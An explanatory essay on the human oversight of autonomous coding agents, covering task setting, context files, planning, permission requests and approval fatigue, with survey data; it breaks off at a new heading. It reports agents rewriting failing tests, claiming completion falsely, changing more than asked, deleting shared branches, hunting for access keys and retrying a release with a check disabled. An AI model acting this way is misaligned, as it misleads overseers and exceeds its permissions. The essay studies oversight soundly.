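# Engineering expertise needed for human oversight of autonomous coding agents

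## What coding agents do and where people oversee them

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary words and works on software by itself. It reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Older AI coding tools mostly suggested the next few lines while a person typed, whereas an agent may change a dozen files before anyone looks at the changes. Overseeing an agent means deciding what it should do, what it is allowed to do along the way, and whether to accept the result. The agent's supervisor is the person who makes these decisions and answers for the outcome, whatever their job title.

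### One task from request to merge

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers enter a discount code at checkout and pay 10% less. Several developers share a repository, a folder that holds the shop's source code files and the history of every change to them. One developer starts a coding agent and asks it to add discount codes to the checkout that take a percentage off the order.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of a widely used coding agent, describes a file of standing instructions that the agent loads at the start of each session. A team might use it to require a test for every new feature. The agent also has tools for searching, editing and running commands, and permissions that limit how it uses them. The instructions, tools, permissions and automatic checks around an agent make up its harness.

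The agent then works in a loop that Anthropic divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. It finds and reads the code in the repository that computes prices. It may then propose a plan to store the codes in the database, add a box to the checkout page, change the price calculation and write tests. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent does not edit source files at this stage, so the developer can correct a plan of a few lines before the agent implements it.

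Next come the edits. The central one might look like this:

```
  total = sum(item.price for item in basket)
- return total
+ if code is not None and code.is_valid():
+     total = total * (100 - code.percent) / 100
+ return round(total, 2)
```

Programmers call such a listing a diff. A minus sign marks each removed line, and a plus sign marks each added line.

To store the codes, the agent must also run a command that alters the shop's database. Allowing or refusing a step like this is action approval. It differs from judging code because a command can delete data and leave no trace in the code, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out. Sometimes software makes the decision instead of a person. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in a mode where an automatic filter, called a classifier, checks most actions and blocks the risky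 ones without asking anyone.

The agent now runs the test suite, programs that run the code and check its behaviour against expected results. An older test fails because it calls the price calculation in the old way, without a code. The agent reads the error message, fixes the problem and runs the tests again. They pass, and it stops. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent in such a session stops when it judges the task complete or needs more context, so the developer can conclude from a finished run only that the agent found nothing more to do.

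The change goes to the team as a pull request, a proposal that someone should check before it joins the shared code. In code review, a reviewer reads the change and accepts it, sends it back or rejects it. If the reviewer accepts it, someone merges it into the shared code, and the team releases it to production, the live shop where customers pay money.

Some coding agents work while the developer does something else. For example, a developer can assign GitHub's coding agent an issue, which is a written description of a bug or a wanted feature. The agent plans, opens a pull request, writes the code, runs the tests and asks for review. It works on its own branch, a separate line of changes, and keeps revising until the developer approves. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains how to follow the agent's progress in session logs.

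In either arrangement there are four points at which a person can act:

- **Before the start**, by writing the request and the standing instructions and by setting permissions.
- **During the plan**, by correcting or rejecting it.
- **During the run**, by approving actions, watching, or interrupting. In Claude Code one key stops the agent, and a typed correction reaches it before its next step.
- **After the run**, by reviewing the diff, trying the software and deciding on the merge.

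Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found oversight work at all four in their interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Timing matters partly because some mistakes are harder to undo than others. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can restore the earlier version. Anthropic warns that these copies do not cover databases or other remote systems. In the shop's case, a bad edit to the price calculation is easy to reverse, while a bad database command may be much harder.

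### Autonomy and the five roles of the user

An agent's autonomy is how much it does and decides between one human check and the next. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can have a lot on a simple, well-defined task. The paper distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user, using the example of an agent that researches an economic question. The table applies these roles to the discount code.

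| Level and role | What the developer sees | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Their own work, with suggestions from the agent on request | The plan, every design choice, and whether to use each suggestion |
| 2. Collaborator | A shared plan and all of the agent's work as it happens | Who does what; they might keep the price calculation and delegate the checkout page, and can take over at any time |
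| 3. Consultant | The plan, the progress, and questions such as whether the discount applies before tax | Preferences and direction; they request changes instead of making them |
| 4. Approver | The plan, for information only, and requests when the agent is stuck or reaches a consequential step | Whether to allow the database change or supply a password |
| 5. Observer | A log of activity | Whether to switch the agent off |

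The change from consultant to approver matters more than it may seem. An agent asks a consultant open questions, such as how a discount should interact with tax. It asks an approver at most to confirm the rule it has already picked, and may not ask at all if it does not class the rule as consequential. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, since an agent cannot always tell which actions are consequential. They also worry that disengaged users will approve whatever they are shown. They think the approver role suits work with many low-stakes decisions, while the operator role suits high-stakes work that requires expertise. The observer role is harder to justify, but they allow for it where human intervention would make the result worse, or where the agent runs in a closed environment and cannot affect anything outside it.

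Real coding tools fit the five roles only roughly. When Wu and colleagues put the roles into a draft questionnaire, pilot participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, and the team replaced them with a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. One likely reason for the difficulty is that a developer can pass through several roles in an afternoon, and can usually edit files by hand, which someone strictly in the consultant role may be unable to do. The roles also cover only what the person does while the agent works. A developer who just observes the run may still review the pull request line by line afterwards. In that case, high autonomy postpones human judgement rather than removing it, and the reviewer has to assess all the agent's decisions at once.

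Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About 53% gave agents high autonomy in testing, compared with 34% in planning. The type of activity explained only 2.1% of the variation in the autonomy ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. Most of the remaining variation has no clear explanation. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, but the results suggest that the riskiness of the work alone doesn't determine how closely developers supervise agents.

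### Four kinds of knowledge

A supervisor who wants to judge the discount code properly may need to know about quite different things.

One thing the overseer needs to understand is the business. The request didn't say whether the 10% discount comes off before or after sales tax, whether it covers delivery, or whether a customer may combine two codes. The agent settled these points when it wrote the calculation, perhaps without identifying them as open questions. Knowledge of the problem that the software serves is called domain expertise, and a shop manager who has never programmed may have more of it than the developer.

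Programming knowledge applies to any software. The diff above rounds the total to two decimal places, but an experienced programmer knows that the total can still come out a cent wrong because computers commonly store decimal fractions only approximately. Payment code often counts in whole cents for this reason. The programmer would also ask where the shop checks that a code is valid, since a customer can bypass a check that runs only in their browser.

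Reviewers also need to know the particular system. If the shop's refund code adds up the listed prices of the returned items instead of looking up what the customer paid, then after the merge a customer can buy at 10% off and get the full price back. Every line of the diff may be correct, because the fault is in a file the agent never opened. To catch it, a reviewer would have to know about the refund code or think to search for it. Knowing the system includes knowing its architecture, which covers how the system is divided into parts, how those parts are allowed to depend on each other, and which decisions would be hard to reverse.

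Finally, a supervisor may need to know how agents fail. When the older test failed, the agent could have fixed the price calculation or rewritten the test, and either change would have made the tests pass. Someone who has seen agents weaken tests will look at the changed tests early. Agents also stop too soon. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers often encountered agents that claimed to be finished when parts were missing or broken.

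The survey also asked why developers intervene. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or taken the wrong direction, which a person can see only if they know what the task was for. 54% had stepped in because the approach was wrong or overcomplicated, which takes knowledge of programming and of the system to judge, and 51% because the agent changed more than they asked. These reasons match the four kinds of knowledge only loosely, since the questionnaire did not ask what respondents needed to know to notice the problem. The answers do suggest that oversight takes more than skill at reading code. One person does not need all of this knowledge, since a team can pair a developer who knows the system with a colleague who knows the tax rules.

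### How common agents are

Use of agents has grown quickly, though survey estimates of its extent differ. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of respondents used AI agents at work. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reported 59% in late April 2026, with daily use up from 14% to 37%. The later survey had only 1,100 respondents, and its question covered agents for any kind of work, not just coding.

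JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives much higher numbers. Between May and July 2026, 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% did so daily. JetBrains, which sells coding tools, surveyed more than 15,000 developers and weighted the answers to represent developers worldwide. Stack Overflow's respondents included students, researchers and executives, which probably explains part of the gap.

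Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from October, reports that 66% of AI users work with coding agents. This newest figure leaves out people who use no AI, so it does not continue the series from 31% to 59%. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) adds that the survey's wording on AI use changed that year and that respondents choose to take part rather than being randomly sampled. It seems safe to say that most professional developers used agents regularly by mid-2026, but the exact share is unknown.

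Developers still supervise most of this use closely, and so far they have used agents mostly where they are well placed to judge the result. Stack Overflow found in April that 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. In October, 67% of those developing with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew, and only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

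### How much skilled review, and by whom

That arrangement is hard to sustain because agents produce code faster than people can read it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, argues that people who insist on inspecting every line become the bottleneck and should work on the harness instead. On this view, when an agent produces a bad discount calculation, the developer should improve the instructions and checks that let it through, as well as fix the calculation. Morris also reports the opposing view that only close involvement with the code keeps its quality up, and grants that a developer can often fix in seconds something an agent keeps failing to repair. Building a good harness also takes skill, since a developer has to know, for example, that refunds need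 a check before they can write one.

How much oversight a coding agent needs surely depends on the stakes. In *Taking Agentic Engineering End to End*, Morris (2026) says that what counts as "working" software depends on who uses it and what happens if it goes wrong, from annoyance to catastrophe. The need for oversight also depends on how easily a person can verify the output, which in turn depends on what that person knows. In Stack Overflow's annual survey (2026), about 48% of respondents trust AI output when they can easily verify it, while 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

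One question is how much skilled human review is needed as agents become more autonomous, and how much of that review better harnesses or other agents can replace. The other is who will be able to do the rest. Today's supervisors learned to judge code largely by writing it. If agents write most of the code and employers decide they need fewer beginners, the next generation of supervisors will have to learn another way.

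## Setting the task, and what the supervisor must know

Oversight of a coding agent starts before the agent writes any code, when the supervisor decides what to ask for and what to rule out. If the supervisor makes a decision at this stage, a reviewer does not have to find it in a diff later. Researchers disagree about whether knowing the problem or knowing how to program helps more in making these decisions well.

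### A vague request and a precise one

The developer at the online shop asked the agent to add discount codes to the checkout that take a percentage off the order. A more careful developer might have written this:

> Add percentage discount codes to the checkout. The discount applies to goods but not to delivery, and comes off before sales tax. Customers can use one code per order. Check on the server that the code exists and has not expired. Calculate in whole cents. Store what the customer paid for each item, and base refunds on that amount. Ask me before you change an existing test. For now, write only the price calculation and its tests. For example, $20.00 of goods and $5.00 delivery with a 10% code comes to $23.00 before tax.

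The short request leaves all of this to the agent.

| Open decision | What can happen if the request doesn't settle it | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Does the discount cover delivery? | The agent takes 10% off $25.00 and charges $22.50 instead of $23.00 | The shop manager |
| Can customers combine codes? | Two 10% codes take off 19% or 20%, depending on how the agent applies them | The shop manager |
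| Does it come off before or after tax? | With 8% tax on $20.00 of goods, the customer pays $19.44 either way, but the shop records $1.44 or $1.60 of that as tax | An accountant |
| Where does the shop check the code? | The check runs only in the browser, where a customer can bypass it | A programmer |
| What does a refund pay back? | The customer gets the full listed price | Someone who knows the refund code |
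| May the agent edit old tests? | The agent rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the calculation | Someone who has worked with agents |

The tax decision is easy to miss because a test that compares only the final total would pass either way. Someone who understands the shop's accounts has to raise it.

Even the longer request omits a detail that few people would think of before starting. Suppose a customer buys four items at $1.25 each with a 10% code and pays $4.50. Each item then cost 112.5 cents, which the shop can't store in whole cents. The agent still has to decide which two items to record at 113 cents and which two at 112, and this determines how much the customer gets back for returning each one.

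*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) measured how missing requirements affect coding agents' success. It used 100 tasks built from real jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 in total on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each task began with an incomplete request, and a second AI agent that knew the full requirements played the client. GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the acceptance tests on 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions, 49% when it could question the client first, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the corresponding figures were 5%, 39% and 71%.

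For these two models, missing information caused more failures than weak programming did. The 6% probably overstates the harm of vague requests, since the tests call the software in a fixed way that an agent may be unable to guess. But the simulated client always knew the answer, which real clients often don't. A shop manager, for example, may never have thought about half-cents.

Questions also help more with some gaps than with others. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents succeeded 12.5 percentage points less often when part of the goal was missing than when the goal was ambiguous. It estimates that answering the agents' questions would turn that deficit into a 5-point advantage, mainly because agents would complete more of the task. The answers would do little to stop agents from breaking constraints, so a supervisor who cares about a limit, such as leaving the tax tables alone, should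 state it without waiting for the agent to ask.

### Standing instructions and limits

Some rules apply to every task, and developers usually put them in a file of standing instructions, also called a context file and often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The shop's file might include the rules that all prices are in whole cents and that nobody edits the tax tables without permission.

Two studies give different impressions of how well agents follow context files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects, with and without the developers' own context files, and found that the agents followed the instructions well. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared the context files of real projects with the code that agents later committed. Agents always followed 54% of the roughly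 2,050 instructions that could be checked, and never followed 37%.

The results differ partly because Gloaguen and colleagues looked at how agents worked, for example whether they used the tools that a file named, while Voria and colleagues looked at the files that agents left behind. Voria and colleagues' numbers are also rough. About a quarter of the instructions could be tested on only one relevant commit, and in a sample of the team's measuring scripts checked by hand, 71% measured the right thing. Still, average compliance was only 38% for instructions about architecture and 49% for those about testing, compared with 70% for instructions about building and running the software. Developers probably shouldn't rely on an instruction in a file to protect their system's architecture.

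Agents that follow their instructions don't necessarily write better code either. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, context files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance. Files written by an AI model lowered it slightly, and both kinds raised running costs by roughly 20%. The team recommends that developers include only what an agent could not learn from the project's ordinary documentation. By that standard, the shop's context file would include the rule about whole cents but not a description of the project's folders.

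Sometimes the instructions are false. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 written rules about which parts of a system may use which other parts. Existing code already broke 33 of them when they were written, and nearly all of these stayed broken. An agent in such a project reads a rule that the code contradicts. To write a true rule, a developer has to know how the system works today as well as how the team would like it to work.

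Ghimire and Damian also report earlier experiments in which the most helpful rules were prohibitions, such as telling agents not to rewrite unrelated code, and in which agents followed instructions less well as a session went on. For important rules, a permission setting or an automatic check is safer than a written instruction, because it still applies when the agent stops following instructions. Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues kept a list of things their agents must never delete. Others had never changed the default settings, and several felt they had little control over what the agent did anyway.

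### Agreeing a plan and cutting it into pieces

For anything larger than a small fix, many developers draft a plan together with the agent. One participant in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues learned to do this after leaving an agent alone on a project. The agent made an important technical decision in one part, then hours later made a different one elsewhere without accounting for the first. Another participant writes the central few lines of code by hand when the agent's plans keep missing the main idea.

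A plan can also do harm. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent on standard repair tasks, with four models and eight variations of the plan. Compared with having no plan, the agent solved more tasks with a standard plan and fewer with a poor one. A supervisor who can't tell a good plan from a poor one may therefore do better to let the agent follow its own routine.

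Developers then cut the plan into pieces. One of those interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted each piece to have "minimal side effects" and to be "testable independently". For the discount codes, the division might look like this:

1. **The price calculation.** It takes a basket and a code and returns an amount in cents. It needs no database and no web page, so a developer can test it with a handful of examples like the $23.00 order.
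2. **Storage of the codes,** with their percentages and expiry dates. Only this piece changes the database.
3. **The record of what the customer paid,** and the refund code that reads it.
4. **The box on the checkout page,** which calls the other pieces and calculates nothing itself.

If the calculation is wrong, the developer finds out before the agent builds more on top of it. Small pieces also leave the agent less to guess, since each has a stated input and output.

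The difficult part is seeing how the pieces depend on each other. The first and third both use the price paid per item, and each could pass its own tests even if their amounts differ by a cent. A person who doesn't know that refunds exist would leave out the third piece. Dividing a task therefore draws on both programming skill and knowledge of the particular system, even before anyone writes code.

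Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers set tasks for coding agents. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six steps at once. The median across participants was 1.8 steps per prompt. One developer wanted users to be able to score annotations from 1 to 4. In the prompt, the developer specified the keys that set the score, the corner of the screen where it should appear and the data types that needed a new field. The developer listed three steps and asked the agent to do only the first.

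There is some disagreement about how much detail is useful. Many teams now have the agent work from a specification, which states what the software must do and gives someone a basis for checking the change. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 public projects for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026). The guidance for the two most widely used tools is to keep implementation detail out of the specification, yet an estimated 78% of specifications in those projects contained some. People added it when a task was complex or required information the agent didn't have, such as details of an internal interface. They mostly skipped specifications for small tasks and bugs, and one practitioner said that an urgent repair leaves no time for the procedure.

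Too much literal detail can mislead an agent. A participant in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the example of a route from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent told about the stop may write T into the program, while a good developer would let the user choose where to stop and for how long. In the shop, a request for "a SUMMER10 code that takes off 10%" could produce software that handles only that promotion.

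Some of the practitioners interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues said that drafting a specification mainly helped them find out what they wanted, because they noticed unsettled questions when they read the agent's draft. A specification seems unlikely to help in this way if nobody reads it, and most users of these tools read the specifications only partly or gave them to another agent to review. One participant in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) predicted that "nobody will be interested in reading all the things that agents created". The same paper found fewer bugs in projects with better specifications, but the correlation was weak (−0.18), and it may only mean that careful teams both write better specifications and produce fewer bugs.

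### What developers do in practice

Dhanorkar and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence on how developers supervise agents at work. In July and August 2025, they interviewed 17 developers, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. They sorted the oversight work into four forms, one for each point at which a person can act: control in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring during the run, and review afterwards.

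The participants talked most about review and rarely monitored. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and the others skimmed it. When something went wrong during a run, they usually noticed indirectly, for example because the agent was taking unusually long. Two found it hard to correct an agent midway, and one usually stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. The researchers suspect that monitoring was rare because the participants gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. If so, monitoring this little may be reasonable for small tasks but risky for long ones.

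Review was slow, so the participants had found four shortcuts.

One participant treats the plan as a record of what the agent did, objecting if something in it looks wrong but not caring what happens in between. This saves a lot of reading but works only if agents follow their plans. Hirzel and Jabbarvand found that they sometimes don't, although periodic reminders of the plan reduced the violations. A plan to "update the refund code" is evidence of what the agent intended at the time, but the developer has to look at the diff to learn whether the agent did it.

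A second shortcut was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and a third was to skim. One developer glanced over the names and inputs of new functions, then compared the agent's summary with the reasons it had given. A reviewer who skims can notice a function that shouldn't exist but is unlikely to notice that one is missing.

The fourth shortcut was to trust the agent when working with unfamiliar languages or libraries. One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another said of unfamiliar software libraries, "I usually will have to trust the model". This seems to me the most worrying of the four shortcuts, because it removes the check where the supervisor is least able to notice an error.

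Twelve of the study's 17 participants worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. The five from elsewhere described similar experiences, but nearly all had generous budgets and good tools. The four forms partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run. Seventeen interviews are enough to establish that these practices and shortcuts exist among experienced users, but not how common the shortcuts are, how often they let errors through, or whether developers still behave this way with the stronger agents of late 2026.

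Huang and colleagues found a similar reluctance to hand over the design. They observed 13 developers and, between August and October 2025, surveyed 99 with at least three years of professional experience. Eleven of the 13 controlled the design themselves, and the other two were only debugging. The observed developers again read less code where they knew less. Nine worked in areas they knew and reviewed every change the agent made, while three others worked on unfamiliar tasks and let the agent lead the implementation, watching its decisions and the program's behaviour without necessarily reading the code.

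In the survey, 50 of the 99 respondents mentioned driving the architecture or requirements themselves. Twenty-eight thought agents could carry out well-defined plans, and 2 thought they couldn't. For business logic and other tasks that need domain knowledge, 15 thought agents unsuitable and 2 thought them suitable. Nobody said that an agent could replace human decisions. The respondents already liked AI tools, so their opinions show what enthusiastic professionals were willing to delegate in 2025. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that keeping control produced better software.

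### Domain expertise against coding skill

A much larger study suggests that this division of labour is typical. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. The study used a model to identify the meaningful decisions in the transcripts and attribute each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

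These shares count every decision equally, regardless of its importance. How to round a discount determines what customers pay, even though it looks like an execution decision. A person can therefore make most of the planning decisions and still leave an important one to the agent.

Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion from the same data: success depends on how well people understand their problem, not on whether they have training in coding. The model rated each user's expertise at the task, from novice to expert, and judged whether the session succeeded. A session counted as a verified success only if there was also at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation.

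Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above, so most of the gain came from basic competence rather than mastery. Experts got about 12 actions from each instruction, while novices got five. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

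Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Counting partial success, the rates were 89% and 88%.

This may not settle the matter, partly because the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts. The model treated precise instructions, requests for verification and corrections of the agent as signs of expertise. A user who asks for tests may look more expert, and if the tests pass, they help the session count as a verified success. A session that goes badly for other reasons may also make its user look confused. Anthropic compared sessions with similar work, value and subject matter, which reduces the chance that experts merely chose easier tasks but doesn't make the two ratings independent.

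More importantly, the expertise rating mixes domain knowledge with coding skill. Anthropic's example of an expert is someone with deep knowledge of the codebase and its technical environment, while a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner. The gap between 15% and 33% therefore can't show that domain knowledge matters more than coding skill.

The comparison of occupations comes closer, but a job title is a poor measure of skill, since a physicist may have programmed for twenty years. Anthropic could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions, and lawyers who choose to use a coding agent are probably not typical lawyers. I think the data do support the narrower claim that many people outside software jobs can get working code for tasks they understand. They also suggest that someone who knows little about the task will struggle with the same tool.

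Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, tested coding knowledge more directly. They had 100 students in Zurich build and extend small web applications by describing them to an AI system, without ever seeing the code. The students also took tests in computer science, writing and general reasoning. A grader who did not know their test scores marked the finished applications.

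Computer science scores correlated with performance at 0.39 and writing scores at 0.29. After the researchers adjusted for general reasoning, the correlations fell to 0.28 for computer science and 0.19 for writing, and the one for writing was no longer statistically significant. The code was hidden, so the stronger students can't have done better by reading it. They may have been better at breaking a problem into parts or at describing exactly how a program should behave, which the precise discount request also required.

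A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation between students, so most of the variation has other sources. The study can't show that teaching someone computer science would improve their results. Every participant had already taken an introductory course, so it provides little evidence about people who have never programmed. None of the tasks required specialist knowledge of a field such as accounting, so it also can't show whether coding skill matters more than domain expertise. The result is still evidence against the idea that programming knowledge stops being useful once nobody looks at the code.

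The developers studied by Huang and colleagues would probably reject a choice between domain expertise and a coding background. Eleven of the 13 observed and 65 of the 99 surveyed called their existing "domain expertise" critical to using agents well, but they meant a mixture that included understanding code, debugging and turning a product description into a workable plan. Anthropic uses nearly the same phrase for something it contrasts with a coding background, so the two findings agree less than their wording suggests.

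The most specific account of what programming experience contributes is *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (Böckeler, 2025), which is now rather old. Böckeler, a developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks with more than 20 years of experience, listed the corrections she had made while using agents for several months and sorted the agents' mistakes by how far their effects reached.

Some of the agents' mistakes only slowed Böckeler down. When a build failed, an agent changed the settings for the type of processor, but the real cause was a folder of packages copied from a different type of machine. Böckeler had seen that problem many times and recognised it quickly. Other mistakes would have affected her colleagues. After an out-of-memory error, an agent raised the memory limit without checking why the build needed so much, which would have left someone else to find the cause later.

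The last group made the code harder to change. Agents rebuilt parts of the interface that already existed, wrote tests that duplicated other tests, and added features nobody had requested. All of this worked at the time, and a team might not notice the problems for weeks or months. Böckeler wrote that her experience mattered most here, but she thought catching a misunderstood requirement took attention more than special development skill.

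Agents have improved enormously since March 2025, so her list doesn't show how often they make these mistakes now. It is also one person's account of her own work. But she also observed that the faults needing the most programming experience were the slowest to appear, which is still useful. Anthropic measures success only up to the end of a session, so its study cannot show whether anyone kept the code, or what happened when somebody tried to change it six months later. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a person in the conversation. These sessions are a substantial share of use, and they give a supervisor the fewest chances to step in.

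If programming skill helps mainly with maintenance, people in software occupations could have a small advantage within a session and a large one over the life of a system. Nobody has yet measured the long-term advantage. The question matters in practice because a non-engineer has built a health-care platform with agents. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026), a detailed case study of agent-built software, followed one engineer with long experience and leaves open whether a domain specialist could have achieved the same.

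For now, what a supervisor must know probably depends on how long the code has to last and who else relies on it. An accountant who wants a script for the monthly accounts can compare its output with figures they already understand, and can discard the script if it breaks. A manager supervising work on the shop's checkout can confirm that the example order comes to $23.00, but may not think to ask what data the refund code reads, and other developers will have to build on the agent's solution for years. Supervising the checkout work therefore requires knowledge of both the shop's rules and its code.

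## Approving actions and interrupting an agent at work

Of the four pieces of the discount work, only storing the codes changes the shop's database. The agent writes a short file of database instructions and runs it. The instructions appear in the diff, but the diff doesn't show which database the agent ran them on. If the agent ran them on the live database and a faulty instruction replaced the table of orders, the orders are gone before anyone opens the pull request. An agent can also do harm without changing any code, for example by reading a file that holds the shop's payment password and sending the password to an outside service.

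An agent's actions need a separate check from its code. A code reviewer looks at finished work and can return to it later, but an approver has to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of other work. The approver also has to know which databases, passwords and machines the agent can access. Someone who understands the company's rules and code may not know this.

### What a permission request leaves out

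Tools differ in which actions trigger a request for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sorting actions by the harm they could do. Reading and searching files need no check because they can't alter anything. In auto mode, edits inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked, since the developer can review and reverse them later, but software checks most shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests and changes outside the folder. In the older manual mode, the agent asks the person about all of these, including edits inside the folder.

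Suppose the developer works in manual mode. When the agent reaches the database step, it pauses and shows a command like this:

```
psql "$DATABASE_URL" -f add_discount_codes.sql
```

The developer can allow the command once, tell the agent not to ask again about such commands, or refuse. `psql` is a program that sends a database the instructions in the file named at the end of the command. `DATABASE_URL` stands for an address saved elsewhere on the computer. The command doesn't show what the file contains or which database the address belongs to. A developer who set up the computer may remember that the address leads to a test copy. Someone who joined the team last week would have to look it up, and a shop manager might not know to check.

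Anthropic gives several examples adapted from a log of incidents at the company. Each one would have required the approver to know something different:

| What the agent tried to do | What an approver needed to know |
|---|---|
| Asked to "clean up old branches", it started deleting branches on the shared server | Whether the person meant only the copies on their own computer |
| Asked to "cancel my job", it chose the job with the most similar name on a shared group of machines | The job's exact name and who owned it |
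| After a login error, it searched settings files for other access keys | What each key was for and what it could open |
| After a check blocked a release, it tried again with the check switched off | Why the check was there and who relied on the system |

General programming skill doesn't help much with the first two. The commands do what they appear to do, but the agent has picked the wrong target. Anthropic notes that such actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

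### When requests come too often

A person who answers dozens of permission requests a day may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness, since most commands are harmless.

An experiment in the same article provides stronger evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

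The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no data of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also used the result to support a product decision, since its automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The fall from 17% to 5% may overstate the effect of fatigue, because people who click without reading could reach their fiftieth request sooner. But fatigue can't explain why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command near the start.

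Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some rules people write also allow more than they may realise. For example, a developer tired of requests to run tests might let the agent run any Python command, which permits almost anything because a Python program can delete files or contact other machines.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

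Wu and colleagues also asked survey respondents how often they approved seven types of action without close review in their everyday work. The share who said they often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely as the rest to say they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figures were 61% of the 105 careful reviewers and 67% of the others, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Often approving just one of the seven types this way was enough to be counted, and a quick approval can be sensible for a familiar command, so the 61% doesn't measure recklessness.

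Respondents who inspected diffs, however, were less likely to approve sensitive actions without scrutiny. This held for four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to databases or live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

The survey found no sign that developers who give their agents more autonomy compensate by examining risky actions more closely or adding safeguards. The researchers compared autonomy in each of 11 activities with approval habits for each of seven action types. In 48 of the 77 combinations, higher autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review, and autonomy had no clear link with the use of any safeguard. Since autonomy varied far more between developers than between activities, the amount of scrutiny an action gets may depend heavily on who is supervising. Even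 the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven action types without close review more often than other respondents did.

Respondents who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. About 73% of respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowledge of incidents is unlikely to cause carelessness, and some respondents may tick more boxes than others. Still, the result gives little reason to rely on warnings to make developers careful.

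The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and 64% of its respondents were from the United States. The team kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, failed attention checks and implausibly fast answers. These filters may also have excluded some honest respondents. The survey didn't ask which actions people had allowed in advance, and a developer who has already blocked the dangerous commands can reasonably approve the others quickly. About 53% said they restricted what their agents could access, but only 20% logged or audited the agents' actions, so most would find it hard to reconstruct what an agent had done.

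### Skilled monitoring or complacency

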